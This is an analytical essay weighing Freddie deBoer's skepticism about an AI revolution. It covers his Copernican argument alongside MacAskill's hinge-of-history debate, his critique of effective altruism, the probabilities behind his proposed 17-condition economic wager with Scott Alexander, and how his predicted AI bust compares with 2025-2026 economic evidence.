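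The slowdown is a good argument against anyone who extends a curve upward forever. It is a weaker one against Alexander, because the decades he measured are the slow ones and his estimate doesn't require growth to speed up. The historical examples work against deBoer. By his own account, life changed far more between about 1870 and 1970 than it has since. Those hundred years are one long lifetime, or 0.033% of his 300,000 years. A person born in 1870 who adopted the Temporal Copernican Principle would have wrongly presumed that nothing special was coming.

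### The hinge of history

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has defended a principle similar to deBoer's but more careful. He argues against the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live during the "hinge of history". In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) measures a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given sum then rather than investing it. Whether the present is unusually influential therefore affects what altruists should do with their money. At a 5% return, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so they should wait unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

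DeBoer counts mostly past years, while MacAskill counts future people. If someone knows nothing about his place among them, his chance of being one of the million most influential is a million divided by their number. With 100 trillion people to come, that is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, it is about one in a million trillion. To raise one in 100 million to one in ten, a believer needs evidence roughly ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial result that just reaches statistical significance is about three times likelier if the hypothesis is true, and that the arguments that AI makes our time the hinge of history are informal.

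He also finds the claim "fishy". When someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we suspect the dealer didn't shuffle it. Likewise, people who conclude they live at the most important moment ever should suspect their own reasoning. MacAskill's historical example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because it was the "one moment in 10,000 ages".

Unlike deBoer, MacAskill accepts that the present is highly unusual. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast must be temporary. People are also more likely to discover a decisive technology when technology is advancing quickly. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his view, and it supports Alexander's decision to count progress instead of years. He still expects the most influential people to live later,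 because knowledge has grown over time and they will know more than we do.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that the tiny starting probability depends on assuming humanity will survive to fill the galaxy, an assumption doubted by people who worry about extinction. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, that possibility alone gives each of them a chance of 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or about one in 77,000, of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is still low, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a galactic civilization, so the starting probability depends on how likely one already thinks extinction is.

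MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice, he said he had been comparing forecasters who assume that broad historical trends will continue with those who reason from particular mechanisms. He thought the second group had done better on COVID, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a formal score, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction contests, didn't share many of his views.

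MacAskill's most concrete reason for calling the next five to ten years special is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. His paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is about the problems people would face if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade. He started from a far lower probability than deBoer's and raised it because of what he saw AI doing, a kind of revision that deBoer's principle permits.

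### Arguing from motives

In the Copernican essay, deBoer also suggests that people believe in an AI revolution because they want to be important and so need their times to be important. In "The Rage of the AI Guy", he adds dissatisfaction with modern life as a motive. He reads the predictions as a plea, "take this weight from off of me", from people who are tired of pointless meetings and student loans and afraid of death. He says he isn't judging their character, since every conscious being feels like the protagonist, and that he has to resist the feeling too.

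DeBoer applies the theory to three writers. He admires the rigor of Alexander's post on screening embryos for disease until Alexander wonders whether anyone will still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070, which deBoer takes as a lapse into fantasy about escaping death. He compares Mounk to a man pacing a cell. In the Moltbook essay, he finds "longing" throughout Douthat's work, from the memoir of Harvard to the book on chronic illness, and reads Douthat's enthusiasm for AI as more of that longing.

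DeBoer could be right about why people predict an AI revolution, and the revolution could still come. A patient may desperately want a lump to be harmless, but that doesn't affect the biopsy. Skeptics have motives too. One of deBoer's own readers pointed out that it is comforting to think we won't miss any wonders after we die, and a professional writer has reason to hope that machines can't write. DeBoer's theory also attributes predictions of utopia to longing and predictions of catastrophe to self-importance, so hardly any prediction about AI would count against it.

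Someone's motive can be a good reason to rely less on their word. Suppose a columnist would announce a revolution 90% of the time if one were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. His announcement is almost no evidence that one is coming, because he would probably have made it anyway. MacAskill raises this concern about himself when he admits that he wants the world to take extinction more seriously and may therefore overstate the danger.

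Readers can judge an argument without trusting the person who makes it, though. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk argued that strict regulation and doctors' interests had kept AI from changing medicine much, and that companies must reorganize before a major technology makes them more productive. DeBoer answers some of Mounk's arguments on their merits, for instance by objecting that Mounk neglects monopoly and inequality, and these answers would be just as good without the psychology.

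DeBoer also wrote that he suspected Mounk of handing most of his writing over to LLMs and feeling judged by people who don't. Mounk called the sentence libelous and says he does not use LLMs in this way. DeBoer then added an update saying that he believes Mounk, though he still considers the guess a natural one. In February 2026, deBoer offered Alexander a bet about the economy, which did not require guessing at anyone's psychology.

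### The shell game

DeBoer was already criticizing effective altruism in 2022. *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem* called "doing good well" a worthy project but an absurd way to define a movement, since everyone who wants to do good wants to do it well. He thought the movement's culture rewarded novelty over goodness. He says that within ten minutes of first looking it up, he was reading an argument for exterminating all predators to spare their prey. A reader commented that effective altruists do "99 boring things and 1 crazy thing". The charity evaluator GiveWell was directing about $500 million a year, mostly to deworming, malaria nets and cash for poor Africans, and the reader knew of no money spent on eliminating predators.

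*Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, a response in the newsletter American Dreaming, disputes that effective altruism's core idea is banal. It argues that most people do not find it obvious that a stranger 5,000 miles away could benefit more from their $50 than the local children's hospital would.

DeBoer returned to the subject in late 2023, after a jury convicted the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a celebrated effective altruist, of fraud. In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, he says his case doesn't depend on the fraud. "That which is commendable isn't particular to EA," he writes. Since every sincere donor shares the movement's general aim, he judges it by its distinctive causes, and he finds nothing commendable in them. One is longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He says that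 in practice it has become a fixation on apocalyptic AI. He would keep the work on malaria prevention and clean water but drop the philosophy.

In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander answers that many people share the aim but few act on it. He describes effective altruism as three steps: commit a fixed share of income, traditionally 10%, or work for a charity; think hard about which causes matter most, preferably with some arithmetic; and follow through. He guesses that fewer than a tenth of people take the first step, fewer than a tenth of those take the second, and fewer than a tenth of those who would endorse both follow through, which comes to fewer than one person in a thousand. The figures are guesses, but it is hard to deny that few people do all three. He compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, because many alcoholics want to quit but only some join. He says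 he probably wouldn't give much himself without a public pledge.

His *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published just before, credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, treating 25 million cases of chronic parasite infection, and giving 5 million people clean water. If few people would have funded this work without the philosophy, deBoer cannot assume that the work would continue if the philosophy disappeared.

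*Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, an EA Forum post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), takes that point further. He argues that people odd enough to give a tenth of their income to strangers abroad will also be odd enough to worry about shrimp. He says about half of the movement's money goes to global health and around a third to longtermist causes. His best point is that nobody needs longtermism to want to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive. With eight billion people at stake, cutting the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. DeBoer's objection to longtermism therefore does not defeat the case for AI safety work, provided that the danger is real and the work reduces it.

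DeBoer rejected the advice to ignore the movement's stranger members. "They are the movement!" he wrote under his essay, and he expected them to decide its direction. Eli Lifland, an insider who later worked on the *AI 2027* forecasts, partly agreed. Posting as elifland (2023), he objected that the lives saved did not show that effective altruism had been good for the world overall. Surveys suggested that most highly engaged members put longtermist causes and global catastrophes first, with AI the most common choice. Alexander conceded a mistake, which addressed some of this criticism. His list of the movement's achievements also includes a training method important to ChatGPT and help in founding Anthropic. Anyone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone might count both as harms.

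DeBoer is right that the success of malaria nets doesn't make claims about AI risk more credible. The nets save the same number of children whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, so the 200,000 lives saved are no evidence about the threat. They are some evidence that effective altruists will fund an unfashionable cause when their calculations support it. But global health researchers can find errors in such calculations by running trials and counting deaths, and nobody can test an estimate of human extinction that way. AI would also be just as dangerous if nobody had ever proposed exterminating tigers, so the argument about predators isn't evidence against AI risk.

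## The wager on the economy and the predicted AI bust

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy over the next three years, with payment due on February 14, 2029.

DeBoer chose economic measures because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", he explained in a passage that Kling quotes, while terms like AGI and the singularity let people "move the goalposts endlessly". If AI were about to transform everything, he reasoned, official statistics would show mass job losses, leaps in productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or extreme concentrations of wealth. He was holding himself to the standard he had applied to predictions of doom in 2023, that a claim should be specific enough to be proved wrong.

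DeBoer set 17 conditions for a "normal" economy, and he loses if any one fails. The table gives the chance that traders assigned to each in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold.

| Area | Condition for deBoer to win | Traders' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Unemployment at or below 18% | 89% |
| Labor | At least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labor force | 87% |
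| Labor | No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Growth | Real GDP within −30% to +35% of its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Growth | Productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| Markets | S&P 500 within −60% to +225% of its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Markets | Inflation averages between −2% and +18% a year | 89% |
| Companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35% | 88% |
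| Companies | Five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Knowledge work | Professional and business services jobs down by at most 35% | 87% |
| Knowledge work | Jobs for developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45% in total | 85% |
| Knowledge work | Real median pay in computing and mathematics down by at most 60% | 92% |
| Knowledge work | Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school diploma | 87% |
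| Inequality | Gini coefficient (0 is equal incomes, 1 is one person with everything) below 0.60 | 92% |
| Inequality | Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Inequality | Top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Inequality | Median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

### Alexander's counteroffer

"My median for AGI is more like early 2030s," Alexander replied, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He thought effects this large on the economy might take a few years more, and added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." This was a counteroffer, since it moved the deadline by seven years, though Precariat Musings treats it as acceptance on one condition.

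TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes a February 18 interview with deBoer, reports that he called the longer deadline a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The two men had not agreed on a bet by then, and there is no public sign that they have since.

The accusation fits some AI executives better than it fits Alexander. That same month Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believes that should want to take deBoer's bet. Alexander had put his name to *AI 2027*, so deBoer had some reason to expect him to accept. But Alexander says he told readers when *AI 2027* came out that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving that fast.

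In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. Allowing time for employers and regulators to let it do the work, he sees a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. If those estimates are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by adoption within three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and even then adoption could take until late 2030. His most likely scenario has AI automating more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, so a 2036 deadline would be risky for him too.

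A deBoer win in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence about which of them is right. Suppose someone with Alexander's views gives a normal economy a 90% chance of lasting until then, and someone with deBoer's views gives it 99%. If it lasts, the result favors deBoer's views by only 1.1 to 1. Kling expects deBoer to win the three-year bet, but he expects many or all of deBoer's conditions to fail within six or eight years. In that case, he writes, "skepticism is the wrong place to stand."

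### Seventeen conditions at once

DeBoer took on a risk by requiring every condition to hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance, all 17 would hold about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷). At 90% each, they would all hold about 17% of the time. Multiplying the estimates in the table gives about an 8% chance that all of them hold.

Traders rated his chances far higher. Manifold's market on the whole set, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, was priced at 61%, and Kling also guessed about 60%. The calculation that treats the conditions as independent goes wrong because they tend to fail together. A deep recession would raise unemployment, shrink GDP and lower share prices, and an AI boom could push productivity, GDP and share prices past their upper limits. In the extreme case, a single event with a 10% chance would break all 17 conditions, and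 nothing else would break any of them. Each condition would then have a 90% chance of holding, and so would the whole set.

Traders gave the least likely condition, that no occupational category loses half its jobs, a 71% chance of holding, and the whole set can't be more likely to hold than that. If this price and the 61% for the whole set date from about the same time, they imply that deBoer has an 86% chance of winning if that condition holds (0.61 ÷ 0.71). These prices are rough because traders bet play money and face a three-year wait. One trader who argued for 85–90% overall was an automated account, which another trader said ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

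Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include the condition on job categories, since some tiny category could drop from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving within three years for reasons unrelated to AI, the chance of at least one halving would be about 2% with 23 groups and about 55% with 800 occupations. DeBoer could therefore easily lose even if AI had barely affected the economy. One of his readers proposed counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would have fixed the problem. *zeshen's Shortform*, on LessWrong, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

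Most of the other limits are so wide that deBoer could win even if AI mattered enormously. The terms allow unemployment to reach 17%, a third of professional and business services jobs to disappear, and GDP to grow by 10% a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and most of that range would still count as "normal" under deBoer's terms.

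DeBoer defended the 18% limit in the comments under Kling's post. He said he had understood AI's advocates to be predicting mass unemployment soon, and the rate had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. (TBPN Digest places that peak in the 2008 financial crisis, but unemployment peaked at 10% in that crisis and reached 14.8% in April 2020, during the pandemic.) He had found it hard to choose limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break. Another commenter suggested excluding economic catastrophes that AI had not mostly caused. Someone would then have to judge the cause, and deBoer points out that companies like to blame AI for job cuts that result from overstaffing or poor planning.

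A bet on one number is easier to agree on. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a wager on whether US unemployment will average more than 8% in 2027. If it does, Vasco Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim picks. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo picks. Grilo comes out ahead on average if the chance of such high unemployment is below one in three. AI could transform the labor market far more under deBoer's limit than under this 8% limit before the skeptic lost the bet.

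### How far the economy is from the limits

The economy was far from deBoer's limits when he made the offer. Unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026, according to official figures. About 84% of people aged 25 to 54 were in the labor force, and even in April 2020 that share was close to 80%, far above his minimum of 68%. US output fell by a little over a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so a 30% drop would be larger than the one in the Great Depression. A 35% rise in three years would require output to grow by more than 10% a year.

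So far AI has moved these totals very little. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a huge investment because most of the money is spent on imports. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the accompanying stock market boom. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would add about 6% to GDP by 2029, so AI would have to add nearly fifty times as much as it has so far to exceed deBoer's upper limit.

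Productivity is slightly closer to its limit. According to TBPN Digest, it grew by 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Three more years of 2.7% growth would add about 8%, well under the 20% that deBoer allows. He was wary of reading much into the rise, and Furman later called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

DeBoer expects AI to follow the internet and the smartphone, which he says changed culture profoundly but left productivity growth about where it was in the mid-1990s. In "The Rage of the AI Guy" he also cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the washing machine changed economic life more than the internet did. DeBoer's comparison skips the years from 1995 to 2004, when US productivity grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice its earlier rate. Many economists credit computers with much of that increase. But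 deBoer would still win his wager if AI brought a repeat of that decade.

Even if AI does transform the economy, it might do so too late for deBoer to lose the bet. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, model three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Three years at that pace would raise GDP by 52%, but the wager ends before growth on the extreme path reaches that rate.

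### The bust he thought plausible

In a long footnote to "The Rage of the AI Guy", deBoer had already described how the boom might end in disappointment. He called the story "perfectly plausible" but also "chancy and unpredictable", and he gave no dates, so the parts that have not happened yet still could. Part of the story rests on his claim that LLMs cannot reason or plan, which has held up poorly. The rest is about money, technology and public reaction.

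He first argued that companies were overspending. They had invested hundreds of billions of dollars, while revenue lagged behind and business customers were slow to trust LLMs with critical work. The evidence partly supports him. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, and that the building boom had left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than their businesses brought in. But customers have been less hesitant than he expected. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, reported that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage.

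DeBoer also expected cheap open models, which companies can adapt and run themselves, to undercut models such as GPT and Claude. That has begun to happen. In November 2026 The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. But closed models remain the most capable, and their makers can still charge for them. DeBoer thought specialized systems would beat general ones in fields such as scientific discovery, but general-purpose models have produced some of AI's most striking results in mathematics.

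DeBoer predicted that several LLM companies would flop on the stock market and that share prices would tumble, but the outcome is still undecided. The Chinese developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day. Furman was still describing a stock market boom in November. But a good first day doesn't rule out a later crash, and $3 trillion of commitments would make one more painful.

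The predicted plateau in gains from computing power has not arrived. In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many subjects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though with tools. DeBoer was right that computing power would become scarce and expensive, but scarcity has so far raised the cost of progress without stopping it. The International Energy Agency said in November that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were holding back data centers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, written in mid-2026, nevertheless describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos breaking records in software development.

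He argued that human checking would be "a ceiling, not a bridge" because people would always have to review what AI produced, which would limit how much work it saved. Evidence from software security partly supports him. A review by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, examined Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. AI had found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. But he also expected coding assistants to edit code rather than write whole programs, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. In Utah's acne pilot, physicians check less as the AI's record grows. After the first 100 patients, they review decisions only once the AI has made them, and after the 500th, they review a weekly sample. Close human checking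 there looks more like a temporary stage than a permanent limit, at least for a short list of skin treatments.

Governments have acted much as he predicted, but without the predicted effect. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Yet the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. Neither regulation nor lawsuits have stopped the companies from releasing stronger models, so his prediction of "death by a thousand cuts" has been at most partly borne out.

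Public opinion has also partly turned against AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only one in ten were more excited. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students and that Los Angeles had declared a moratorium for all students. But people may keep using a technology they dislike, and ChatGPT's audience has kept growing. It is not yet clear whether consumers will pay the "major financial premium" deBoer expects for human-made work.

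### The genome and the reactor

DeBoer supports the bust scenario by citing two earlier technologies that disappointed. One is the Human Genome Project, which published its first draft in 2000 and which "the smartest people in the world" had been convinced would change human life forever. In the TBPN Digest interview, he recalled a distinguished geneticist telling his high school class in 1998 that the project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years. He calls the results "notoriously underwhelming".

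He is right about the deadline, but the technology kept improving after the excitement faded. Sequencing one person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. Doctors now choose some cancer drugs based on the mutations in a tumor. Embryo screening also depends on cheap sequencing and on knowing what the genes do. In the same essay where he dismisses the genome project, deBoer writes that such screening "might prove to be a big deal". The genome project is a good precedent for expecting AI to take longer than its promoters say, but not for expecting it to come to nothing.

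DeBoer uses nuclear power as an example of people getting in the way of a technology. He says there was every reason to expect it to become the default source of electricity, "except for those annoying human beings with their annoying demands". It supplies about 9% of the world's electricity today. It went much further in France, where the government adopted a national plan to build reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and nuclear power came to supply roughly 70% of the country's electricity.

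AI is harder to hold back this way, because a reactor needs a site, a license and years of construction, while a programmer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon. The comparison works better for medicine, where regulators decide what a machine may prescribe. Data centers are also more like reactors, since they need land, permits and a grid connection, and local opposition can delay all three.
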